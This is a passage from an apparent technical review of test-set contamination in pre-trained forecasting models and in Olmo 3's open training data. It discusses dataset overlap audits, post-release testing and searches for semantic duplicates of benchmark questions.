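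*Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) describes a similar check of two models whose developers list their real training tables, 122 for TabDPT and 43 for a newer Real-TabPFN. The researchers compared each model's rank among its competitors on tables it had seen with its rank on similar tables it had not, and found no detectable effect of exposure. Models with no pre-training, which could not have benefited from exposure, showed larger differences between the same two groups of tables, so those differences must have come from the choice of tables.

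## Forecasting models and the time series they were trained on

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as a region's electricity demand every half hour or the daily number of views of a Wikipedia page. Conventional forecasting programs learn only from past values of the series they forecast. A pre-trained forecasting model first trains on a large collection of other series. It then predicts the next values of a new series from its recent ones, without further training. Well-known examples are Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai.

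Developers call it zero-shot forecasting when a model forecasts a series it did not train on. *Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) points out that the term means less here than it does for language models. A language model that succeeds zero-shot performs a new kind of task without examples, while a forecasting model performs the same task on a new series. That series often comes from a domain, such as energy or traffic, that is also in the training data. A zero-shot result therefore doesn't imply that the model had never trained on the test domain.

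*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review, reports that the leading models often beat carefully tuned statistical methods in such tests. Its main caveat is that the training data may have included the test series or closely related ones.

### Tracing 401 datasets

Forecasting researchers share a fairly small stock of public datasets, and teams often test their models on data that other teams used for training. Meyer and colleagues read papers, and sometimes source code, to trace how each dataset had been used. They found that only 7% of the datasets had never been used to train any of the 15 models they covered. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites an updated count covering 22 models and 401 datasets, in which about 6% of the datasets, or roughly 24, had never been used for training.

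The Australian Electricity Demand dataset shows how this happens. Lag-Llama and Timer were pre-trained on it. Moirai was trained on the earlier part and tested on the later part. The developers of Chronos and TimesFM kept it out of training and used it as a zero-shot test. Each choice is legitimate, and Meyer and colleagues found no developer who had trained and tested a model on the same data. But the dataset can't be used to compare Chronos with Lag-Llama fairly, because only Lag-Llama was trained on it.

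Exposure differs widely between models, so the 6% figure doesn't mean that the other 94% of datasets inflate every model's score. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checked official documentation for 137 datasets and found that TimesFM 2.0 had trained on 12 of them, Chronos on 19 and the first Moirai on 132. Reporting overlap separately for each model is therefore more useful. The benchmark fev-bench does this, and *TS-ICL* (2026) quotes the benchmark's leakage rates of 1% for TiRex and 0% for Toto.

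### Copies under other names and in other units

Tracing test data to a model's training data depends on dataset names, which are unreliable. The same electricity-use records from 2011 to 2014 circulate as "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL". "Elecdemand" is part of Australian Electricity Demand, with every value divided by 1,000. Names can also suggest an overlap where there is none. Two collections include a ride-share dataset and cite the same source for it, but Meyer and colleagues found that the series describe different vehicles.

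Searching for the numbers themselves can miss a copy whose units or time interval have changed. Suppose demand in four successive half hours is 5,200, 5,400, 5,600 and 5,800 megawatts. In gigawatts, the values are 5.2, 5.4, 5.6 and 5.8. Averaging these to hourly values gives 5.3 and 5.7, which appear in neither half-hourly version. Such resampling is common, and the electricity data in the *TSFMAudit* list appear in both an hourly and a weekly version.

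Rescaling hides a copy from the auditor but usually not from the model. Most forecasting models standardise their input before they process it, for example with

z = (value − mean of the input) ÷ standard deviation of the input.

Once standardised, the four values become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 whether they are in megawatts or gigawatts, so the model receives the same input. An auditor can also standardise the series, but would have to try different averages and starting points. Even then, a close match wouldn't prove copying, because electricity demand follows a similar daily curve in many places.

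### How much an overlap raises a score

The best-known estimate of the effect comes from GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 28 datasets that Salesforce released with a non-overlapping training collection. The Salesforce team trained Moirai on that collection and compared it with an already published Moirai whose training data overlapped with the benchmark by about 0.1%. They measured the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of the error as a percentage of the true value. In Meyer and colleagues' summary, the error of the model with the overlap was 8 percentage points lower on short forecasts, 15 on medium ones and 29 on long ones. The advantage also grew with model size, from 4 points for the small version to 34 for the large one.

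These figures are probably more precise than the evidence supports. The two models trained on different collections, so the overlap was not the only difference between them. On one taxi dataset, the model with the overlap did worse on medium forecasts at all three sizes. The summary table also seems to contain a copying error, because six pairs of figures for a Seattle traffic dataset are identical to six pairs for another dataset. Two of the twelve comparisons account for more than half of the 29-point average, and one of those two is among the repeated figures.

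Meyer and colleagues give a second example, from the benchmark in *FoundTS* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). Three of its test datasets had been in the training data of TimesFM, UniTS and TTM. According to Meyer and colleagues, the overlap led to a mean squared error "47% - 184% lower" than that of the best models without it.

An error can't fall by more than 100%, since it would then be negative. The percentages most likely describe how much higher the other models' errors were. If an exposed model has an error of 1 and another model has an error of 2.84, the other model's error is 184% higher, and the exposed model's is 1 − 1 ÷ 2.84 = 65% lower. By the same calculation, 47% higher becomes 32% lower, so the corrected range would be 32% to 65%.

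The published results only partly support this range. On the Electricity dataset, TimesFM had an average squared error of 0.154, while the best of the models that Meyer and colleagues don't list as exposed had 0.234, which is 52% higher. On the Traffic dataset the gap was 59%, the largest for any of the benchmark's 14 datasets but still far below 184%. The 184% figure may come from results for single forecast lengths, but Meyer and colleagues neither show the calculation nor name the three datasets.

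They found that the best pre-trained model led by only 0.3% to 14% on datasets without leakage, and they concede that a proper comparison would use the same datasets. Exposure probably helped on Electricity, where the three models they name ranked first, second and third out of six. How much it helped is hard to say, because TimesFM also had the lowest error on several datasets where its lead was small, and it may simply be a good model.

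### Leakage through shared events

A model can also learn about a test period without training on the test series. Share prices fell around the world in early 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A model trained on Germany's DAX index for those months has seen roughly how far prices fell and how they recovered, which no forecaster knew in January 2020. It may then do well on the American S&P 500 for the same months, even if the S&P 500 was never in its training data. Meyer and colleagues call this the memorisation of global patterns. It is a form of indirect leakage that an auditor won't find by searching the training data for copies of the test series.

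To check this idea, they trained two versions of a small forecasting network from scratch and tested both on the S&P 500 in 2020. Both versions were trained on two public collections of unrelated series and on the stock indices of other countries. The index data ended in June 2019 for one version and in June 2020 for the other. The extra overlap with the test period made up only 1,600 of about 206,000 training values. They repeated the training ten times with different random starting points.

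For the test months that the second version's training data also covered, its average error was 190 index points, about 12% lower than the 217 points of the first version, which was trained without the overlap. The second version did better in eight of the ten runs. For the later months, the two versions' average errors were nearly equal, at 108 and 109 points, as one would expect if the second version's advantage came from the shared period.

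The experiment is still weak evidence about large pre-trained models, because all ten repeats of the training cover the same index and the same crash. The version without the overlap had also never trained on a comparable crash in share prices, so the version with the overlap may have learned what crashes generally look like, which would be legitimate transfer. Training a third version on the 2008 crash would help to distinguish transfer from leakage.

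Indirect leakage can also occur without a crisis. The data for several models, including Moirai and Toto, include both Melbourne's weather from 2010 to 2021 and counts of the city's pedestrians, which have a test period in April 2020. Rain keeps people indoors, so training on that month's weather could in theory help a model forecast the counts. Meyer and colleagues did not measure whether it does, and they describe the size of such effects as largely unknown.

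### Testing on data from after a model's release

New data arrive every day in forecasting, so researchers can test a model entirely on data from after its developers finished it, an option most other fields lack. The model can't have trained on those test values or on other series from the same months. Developers often don't disclose when their training data end, but outsiders can use a later date as a safe limit. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), a study on forecasting how much share prices fluctuate, uses the date on which the developer last changed the model's file.

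A model may do worse after its cutoff because the later period is harder to predict, so researchers need a control. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) describes one for 120 time series of internet search popularity. The errors of two language models rose by about 13% after June 2024, when their training data ended. The errors of two forecasting models, whose documented training data excluded these series in both periods, changed by less than 2%. The later period was therefore probably no harder to predict, and most of the 13% seems to reflect what the language models had learned about the earlier period. They could have learned it from news articles as well as from the series themselves.

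*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports the most thorough test of this kind. It compared 13 forecasters on data from 2026, after the release of every pre-trained model in the study. Six were pre-trained models from the Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai families, four were classical statistical methods, and three were machine-learning models trained separately on each dataset. The test used seven groups of series from five domains.

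They measured errors with the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

MASE = average error of the forecast ÷ average error of a naive forecast on the input data.

The naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same hour on the previous day. A lower MASE is better. The table gives the lowest average MASE in each of two groups, the classical methods and the pre-trained models.

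| Test group | Series | Best classical | Best pre-trained | Pre-trained error compared with classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia views, daily | 500 | 0.928 | 0.689 | 26% lower |
| Wikipedia views, weekly | 500 | 1.499 | 1.073 | 28% lower |
| Wikipedia views, monthly | 500 | 0.746 | 0.620 | 17% lower |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 1.191 | 1.043 | 12% lower |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 1.024 | 0.895 | 13% lower |
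| Danish electricity, hourly | 46 | 1.045 | 1.155 | 11% higher |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 2.405 | 2.390 | 1% lower |

The researchers compared the 13 forecasters by their rank on each series, because a single unusual series can distort an average score. They excluded one Danish hydroelectric series that was zero almost throughout. Its MASE denominator was therefore tiny, and two neural networks had scores in the tens and hundreds of millions. Pre-trained models ranked first in the first five groups. On electricity, a simple classical method called Theta ranked first. On exchange rates, the researchers could not distinguish any method from the others, including the naive forecast.

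The one loss is inconclusive, because the leading pre-trained models were statistically tied with Theta in a test of only 46 series. Some of the wins are also narrower than they appear in the table. On air quality, one network trained on the test domain's own past data had a MASE of 0.903, less than 1% worse than the best pre-trained model. On weekly Wikipedia views, another such network scored 1.202, and using it as the baseline would reduce the lead from 28% to 11%.

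Even so, these are real successes on data that no model could have memorised, so leakage cannot explain them unless it came through the input data. Statistical agencies often revise their figures months after publishing them. Someone who downloads employment figures today and "forecasts" from January 2026 may give the model December values that the agency corrected in the summer. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, proposes using only the values that were public on the forecast date, and warns that a model tested on older periods may also have trained on the revised figures. Ahmed has tried the procedure only on artificial data.

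### TimesFM and Wikipedia

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that neither the strength of a group's repeating cycle nor its irregularity matched how well pre-trained models did on that group of series. They had expected some property of the series to explain why the models did so well on some groups and not on others. Wikipedia views had almost no measurable cycle but showed the largest gains. Exchange rates were as irregular as Wikipedia views but showed no gains.

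TimesFM's developers say it was trained mostly on Wikipedia page views, on the order of 100 billion values running to late 2023. The test used page views from 2026 at the same daily, weekly and monthly intervals. The model had therefore not been trained on the test values, but it had been trained on a large amount of the same kind of data, much as CLIP had been trained on millions of sketches besides those in its test.

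A large gain on Wikipedia doesn't by itself show that this familiarity helped, since page views might suit any pre-trained model. The researchers therefore compared the pre-trained models with one another. They ranked the six models on every series, with 1 as the best, and computed

difference = average rank of the TimesFM models − average rank of the Chronos models.

The difference was −0.53 on the 1,500 Wikipedia series, so the TimesFM models ranked about half a place better there. It was −0.09 on the other 754 series.

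The difficulty of a series cancels out in this comparison because all the models forecast the same series. Suppose two models have errors of 0.5 and 0.6 on a quiet page, and both errors are ten times as large on a page with a sudden surge of visitors. The first model still ranks one place ahead of the second. If Wikipedia pages were just harder or easier to forecast than the weather, the difference in ranks would not change.

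But a model may be better suited to some kinds of series than others, and ranking doesn't correct for that. Page views jump when someone famous dies or a film comes out, and TimesFM's design might handle jumps better than Chronos's does, regardless of what either model was trained on. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi call their finding an association for this reason. The finding rests on one publicly described training corpus and one matching domain. The study also doesn't report how many page views Chronos was trained on.

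The association is also weak. The rank-biserial correlation is −0.13, on a scale where 0 means no difference and −1 means that every Wikipedia series favours TimesFM more than every other series does. In a random pair of one Wikipedia and one non-Wikipedia series, TimesFM does relatively better on the Wikipedia series about 56.5% of the time, counting ties as half. This result is very unlikely to be chance if the series are independent, but they probably are not fully independent, since all the forecasts in a group start on the same day and one news event can affect many pages.

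On daily Wikipedia views, the error of the newest TimesFM model, TimesFM-3, was 26% below that of the best classical method, and the error of the newest Chronos model, Chronos-2, was 21% below it. Domain familiarity that only TimesFM had would therefore account for about 5 of the 26 points. The two models did equally well on monthly views, and Chronos-2 did slightly better on all four groups outside Wikipedia. If Chronos had also trained on many page views, domain familiarity would explain part of its lead over the classical method too, and 5 points would underestimate the effect of familiarity on TimesFM-3's error.

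### Inferring exposure from how a model adapts

Outsiders who can't inspect the training data can still experiment on the model. A low error proves little, because a smooth seasonal series is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it. TSFMAudit, the method of Li and colleagues, instead fine-tunes the model for ten rounds on the suspect dataset and records how it changes. Their idea is that a model that has already trained on a dataset can improve on it with only small changes to its parameters. After each round they compute

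drop = (error at the start − error now) ÷ error at the start

efficiency = drop ÷ distance that the parameters have moved.

If the error falls from 1.0 to 0.7 while the parameters move by 2 units, the efficiency is 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15. If the parameters have to move by 6 units for the same improvement, the efficiency is 0.05, which is weaker evidence of exposure.

Models also improve quickly on easy datasets, so the researchers compared each model with four references not pre-trained on time series, including two small networks with random starting parameters and a model pre-trained on photographs. A simple statistical classifier turned the differences and ratios into a probability of exposure. They set the threshold high enough that the classifier flagged none of the unexposed datasets used for calibration.

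On the 137 datasets, the method reached a balanced accuracy of 0.603, where guessing would give 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of exposed datasets that the method flags and the share of unexposed datasets that it clears. Using only the model's initial error gave 0.528. The Matthews correlation between the method's verdicts and the labels was 0.125, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method is better than the alternatives the researchers tried, but it is too weak to settle whether a particular model trained on a particular dataset.

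The team also applied the method to TIME, a benchmark of 50 new datasets and 98 forecasting tasks that Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *It's TIME*. The method labelled 97.3% of the pairs of model and dataset as unexposed, and the researchers count all of these labels as correct because the datasets were collected after the models' release. This shows that the method rarely flags an unexposed model, but not that it can detect exposure, since a program that labelled every pair as unexposed would score 100%. If the method was equally accurate on unexposed datasets in the main test, its balanced accuracy of 0.603 there would mean that it detected only about 23% of the exposed ones.

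Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. The researchers labelled a dataset as exposed only if they found this stated in official documents, so "unexposed" means only that they found no such statement. For TiRex, they labelled just 19 datasets as exposed, although its documentation lists GIFT-Eval's training collection, which supplied many of the 137 datasets.

The researchers also report that the method still works on copies with rescaled values. This is a fairly easy test, because their procedure standardises every stretch of data before the model receives it, which undoes most of the rescaling. They did not run a similar test on copies averaged to longer intervals.

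### What hold-outs by date and by domain rule out

A hold-out by date excludes item exposure and shared events if the test starts after every model's release and the inputs contain no later revisions, but it doesn't exclude domain familiarity. In the terms of the bird-sketch example, the 2026 scores contain no leakage but combine domain familiarity with transfer, and the date alone can't separate the two. Such a test also becomes unreliable for later models, because developers can train on it. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore released programs that download fresh data, rather than releasing a fixed dataset.

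Holding out whole datasets, as GIFT-Eval does, keeps the test series out of the training collection if no renamed copies remain there. Models older than the collection may still have trained on the test series, and newer ones avoid this only if their developers use only the collection or check any data they add. The training and test series can also cover the same months, so events that affected both can still leak information about the test.

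Holding out a domain rules out familiarity only with that domain as the researchers define it. A model that has never trained on Wikipedia views may have trained on visits to other websites, which also jump with the news. Information can also leak indirectly if the test period overlaps with the training period. For example, a model trained on hotel bookings from 2020 could be tested on airline passenger numbers from the same year, which reflect the same collapse in travel. Researchers who want to measure transfer therefore have to hold out both the domain and the period.

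Researchers can test a model on newly simulated series without knowing what it trained on, because it cannot have seen the test values. *Foundation or Formula?* compares TimesFM-3 with classical methods on series simulated for the experiment. But many developers also train on simulated series, so a model may have trained on series from very similar formulas. The test also favours the classical methods, because the true formula for some of the series is among those they search. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) instead uses real series from outside the public benchmark collections, and reports that smaller specialised models sometimes do as well as large pre-trained ones.

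Outsiders can test an existing model on an unfamiliar domain only if its developers disclose which domains they trained it on. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose a benchmark that sorts its domains by whether each model's documented training data include them. A more direct experiment would be to retrain TimesFM with other series in place of the Wikipedia page views and test both versions on page views from 2026. The retrained version's increase in error would measure the effect of domain familiarity, which Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's comparison of ranks can only suggest.

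## Searching the open training data of Olmo 3 by meaning

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 published the models' training data, so outsiders can search it for test questions, whereas forecasting researchers have to rely on dataset names. In 2026 a research team searched the data by meaning and found many reworded test questions that ordinary text searches miss. It is harder to establish how much these questions raised the model's scores.

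### What Ai2 released and what it had checked

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 pre-trained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering (a stage called midtraining), and then on long documents. Post-training used example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers. Ai2 released the data for every stage, along with its code and many intermediate versions of the models.

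The developers wrote a program called decon to remove benchmark questions from training data. It checks each document at regular intervals for n-grams from the benchmarks, and when it finds one, it measures how far the match extends on both sides. They ran it mainly on the midtraining data, because models best retain data from late in training. The much larger pre-training corpus may therefore contain test questions that nobody tried to remove.

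To see whether the removed text had mattered, they ran midtraining with and without it. Scores on DROP, SQuAD and Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, were substantially higher with the text left in. Leakage doesn't explain all of this difference, because for DROP, decon had also removed over 60,000 examples from the benchmark's own training split, so the cleaned run had less practice on similar questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model did better without the leaked copies, even though decon had found the whole test in the data. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same effect and attributed it to the leaked problems having a different layout from the test.

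### Looking up exact text

Outsiders can search corpora of this size with infini-gram, a search engine built on a suffix array. A user enters a phrase and gets the number of times it occurs and the documents that contain it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies infini-gram to a model's answer. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the training data, keeps about one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer, preferring long passages with rare words, and shows up to ten source documents for each. For OLMo 2, the previous generation of models, it took about 4.5 seconds to compare an average answer with 4.6 trillion training tokens.

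A genuine match can still reveal little. In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. OLMoTrace searched the post-training data and found one step of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. But this step could occur in the solutions to many problems, so the match doesn't show that the model had seen this one. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as the cause of an answer.

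Exact search also fails when someone has changed the text slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on programs with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival tool on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Each renamed variable interrupts the match, leaving only short fragments that many programs share.

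### Searching by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues therefore searched with embeddings. Embedding the whole corpus was beyond their budget, so they took a random 1% of the pre-training and midtraining data and all the post-training data of Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without a long chain of reasoning. This came to about 260 gigabytes of text, which took eight graphics processors two days. They looked for duplicates of four benchmarks:

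- MBPP, a set of short Python exercises for beginners
- CodeForces, a set of problems from programming contests
- MuSR, from which they used 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each
- ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from clues.

For each programming problem, they ranked the texts in each of five training datasets by cosine similarity. From the top 0.1%, they took either the 100 closest texts or a random 100, and a language model judged whether each was a semantic duplicate of the problem. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem, so a harder, more general exercise counts but an easier one doesn't. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs the first had accepted.

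The search can find related problems that share almost no words, such as MBPP's problem 125 and an exercise in the post-training data. Problem 125 requires finding the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. For 1001000, the answer is 4, because the stretch 001000 has five 0s and one 1. The exercise requires finding the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first problem becomes a case of the second, and the same short program solves both.

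| Benchmark | What the search found |
|---|---|
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates of every problem |
| CodeForces | Semantic duplicates of 75.9% of the problems |
| MuSR | No duplicates, and no text with a similarity much above 0.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles, and a few reworded ones |

The ZebraLogic copies were in the reinforcement-learning data, and Ai2 has since fixed the error. At least 70% of puzzles with grids of 4 × 4 or larger had an exact copy. An earlier version of the paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), gave 70% as the figure for the whole test.

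Olmo 3 Instruct's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and the researchers think copied puzzles in the training data probably caused this. That is plausible, but the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, whose training data contained no copies. Some of the later 4.5-point gain could also be general improvement. Ai2 could test this by repeating the reinforcement learning without the copied puzzles.

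### How reliable the duplicate counts are

The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the judge. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs with the same task. It missed 16.5% of the MBPP pairs and 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. It wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. The researchers describe their figures as lower bounds because the judge missed some pairs and they had searched only part of the corpus.

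False matches inflate the share of problems counted as having a duplicate, because a single match is enough for a problem to count. On unrelated MBPP pairs, the judge's error rate was 4.5%. If the judge checked 100 texts for a problem with no duplicates, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The second model presumably removed many of these errors. The MBPP result also holds without the long list of candidates, since the closest match alone was judged a duplicate for about 90% of the problems. For CodeForces, that figure was 28%, so the 75.9% depends much more on the judges.

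The CodeForces judges also used a looser standard than the paper's definition suggests. Under their instructions, a training problem counted as a duplicate if it shared a key insight with the test problem or solved a significant part of it. Of the confirmed CodeForces duplicates, 63% had different problem statements but the same underlying algorithm. The 75.9% figure is therefore better evidence that the training data contained helpful ideas for most of the test problems than that it contained the problems themselves.

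A duplicate also does not always contain a correct answer. One of the MBPP duplicates, a C-style function for the volume of a sphere, multiplies by 4/3, which C rounds down to 1 when both numbers are integers, so the result is a quarter too small. The MBPP judge had instructions to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions.

### What a 1% sample can miss

Suppose a test question occurs k times in the pre-training corpus, each time in a different document, and a researcher searches a random 1% of the documents. Each copy has a 99% chance of being outside the sample, so

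chance that the sample contains at least one copy = 1 − 0.99ᵏ.

| Copies in the corpus | Chance of at least one in a 1% sample |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

In the experiments with planted test questions, four copies raised the score of a 1.6-billion-parameter model by 16 points. A 1% sample would miss a question with four copies 96% of the time. Finding no copy of a particular question in the sample is therefore very weak evidence that the model never saw it.

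The evidence is stronger for a whole benchmark. If each of the 250 MuSR mysteries had one copy, each in a separate document, the chance that the sample contained none of them would be 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. Copies of most of the mysteries are therefore unlikely to have been scattered through the corpus. But if only 30 mysteries had a copy, that chance would be 74%. And if someone had uploaded the whole benchmark as one document, a sample of whole documents would miss it 99% of the time.

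These limits apply only to the pre-training and midtraining data, because the researchers searched all the post-training data. The search also found the ZebraLogic copies, which suggests that it would have found any copied mystery. The result of "None" for MuSR is therefore fairly firm for post-training but much less certain for pre-training.

### Training on duplicates

To measure the effect of duplicates on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of half of a benchmark. They then tested it on that half (the seen items), the other half (the unseen items) and a related benchmark. They made the semantic duplicates with language models. For MuSR, they retold each mystery or changed clues that didn't affect the outcome. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, reordered the clues or replaced categories, such as colours with shapes.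 For MBPP, they generated new Python solutions.

| Benchmark (related test) | Fine-tuned on | Seen items | Unseen items | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | Nothing | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Mysteries with many changed clues | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | Nothing | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
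| | Reworded puzzles | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| | Puzzles with all three changes | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | Nothing | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | New Python solutions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

MuSR best fits shallow generalisation, in which a gain extends to a benchmark's other items but not to related benchmarks. Accuracy rose by over 20 points on both seen and unseen MuSR mysteries, while it stayed flat on TrueDetective, another set of detective stories. However, Olmo 3 was already scoring close to chance (about 24%) on TrueDetective, so the test may have been too hard for the model to show any improvement.

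Some of the MuSR gain also came from the worked answers, which the researchers took from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. With answers from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy after training was 81% to 83%, compared with 86% to 87% in a matching run with Claude's answers. So the fine-tuned model learned partly from another model's reasoning, which a copy of a mystery on a web page wouldn't provide.

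On ZebraLogic, training on reworded puzzles hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by over 8 points. The researchers suspect that these puzzles and their worked answers had become too different from the test. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data also contained many of the "unseen" puzzles, so they were not truly held out. ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, was a poor choice of related test for logic puzzles.

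HumanEval, another set of Python problems, was a better choice, and the result there contradicts the idea of shallow generalisation. Training on new solutions to MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, compared with 7.2 points on unseen MBPP problems. Each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the smaller gain could be chance, though the larger one is less likely to be. The researchers had asked for solutions that differed in structure and had a comment explaining each line, so this data may have taught the model some programming. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers suggest that the richness of the data required some generalisation.

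They also fine-tuned the model on the non-duplicate training texts closest to each benchmark. This did not improve accuracy substantially, so they concluded that the gains come from duplication rather than mere similarity. That conclusion goes too far for MuSR, where the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4 and were not murder mysteries. The comparison therefore doesn't show how training on different murder mysteries would have affected accuracy.

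### A realistic number of duplicates

The experiments above used far more duplicates than a model would normally see, so the researchers estimated a natural rate from MBPP. About 40% of the matches in the top 0.1% were duplicates, which gives 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples for each test problem.

This estimate is uncertain. The search covered about 350 million pieces of text, so the rate would mean about 140,000 duplicates of each MBPP problem, but the paper's appendix mentions tens to a hundred. The smaller number may include only the pairs that the judge examined.

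The researchers then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary post-training examples. In a second version of the data, they replaced 500 of the examples with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each mystery. In a third, they used exact copies instead. After ten passes through the data, the models scored as follows on the other 125 mysteries:

| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
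|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised the scores by 10 to 11 points, even though the models hadn't trained on any version of these mysteries. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the run without duplicates fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. For the two Qwen models, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effects of semantic duplicates from those of exact copies.

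Each mystery had four duplicates per 10,000 examples, as planned. But all 125 mysteries had duplicates, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the training data, compared with none in the first version. The gain on unseen mysteries therefore combines any effect of duplication with the effect of practising this kind of story. Training another model on 500 newly generated mysteries with different plots would separate the two. If that model improved just as much, the gain would come from domain familiarity or task exposure, and the duplicates would have had no special effect. Either way, the experiment shows that holding back half of a benchmark's items doesn't protect them if the training data contain other items made in the same way.

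### Exercises that several people invent

Another MBPP problem asks for a function that reverses only the vowels in a text. The search found a Java program that does this, but it dates from 2018, three years before MBPP was published, so it can't be a copy of the test question. The program's examples include the word "leetcode", the name of a popular website for programming exercises, which may be the source of the program and perhaps of the MBPP question too. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that many semantic duplicates may come from people independently inventing similar exercises.

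Whether such a program counts as leakage depends on how much it raises the score, regardless of who wrote it first. To measure that, researchers would have to remove every duplicate. But any introduction to programming teaches people to flatten nested lists and pick out even numbers, so this would also remove a lot of ordinary teaching material. Leakage can't be separated from domain familiarity in this case, and it seems more useful to treat an MBPP score as a measure of how well the model knows standard exercises.

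CodeForces is different because its problems are meant to make contestants find the solution themselves. If the training data contained the key idea for a problem, a correct answer is weaker evidence that the model can work out such ideas, even if whoever wrote the training example had never seen the contest.

Spiesberger and colleagues accept that shallow generalisation may be enough in practice, because developers may want to train on every common task and the resulting model can be very useful. But they argue that these developers should say openly that training and test data were not strictly separate. They also warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated. They could find the duplicates only because Ai2 had published the data, and criticising only open models would discourage other developers from publishing theirs.

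### Practising the test's format

Ai2 deliberately included instructions with answers and worked reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining data. With the total amount of data held constant, this raised the average score on Ai2's own set of benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7, and the score on the mathematics part from 43.1 to 48.7. These gains could occur without test questions in the data, because the model may have become better at the kind of task that the benchmarks contain.

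Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much such practice distorts comparisons between models. They consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to report adding instructions and question-and-answer material to pre-training. To compare models that had used different amounts of computing, they fitted

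accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here C is the compute used in pre-training, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, r is the score from guessing, and α is how fast accuracy then rises. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal compute. This lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to a statistically insignificant 0.5 points on both tests. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

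To check the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned some of the older models on the practice data and left identical copies untouched. The fine-tuned models led the copies by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After they trained both groups further on the same data, the lead was 0.6 points on both tests.

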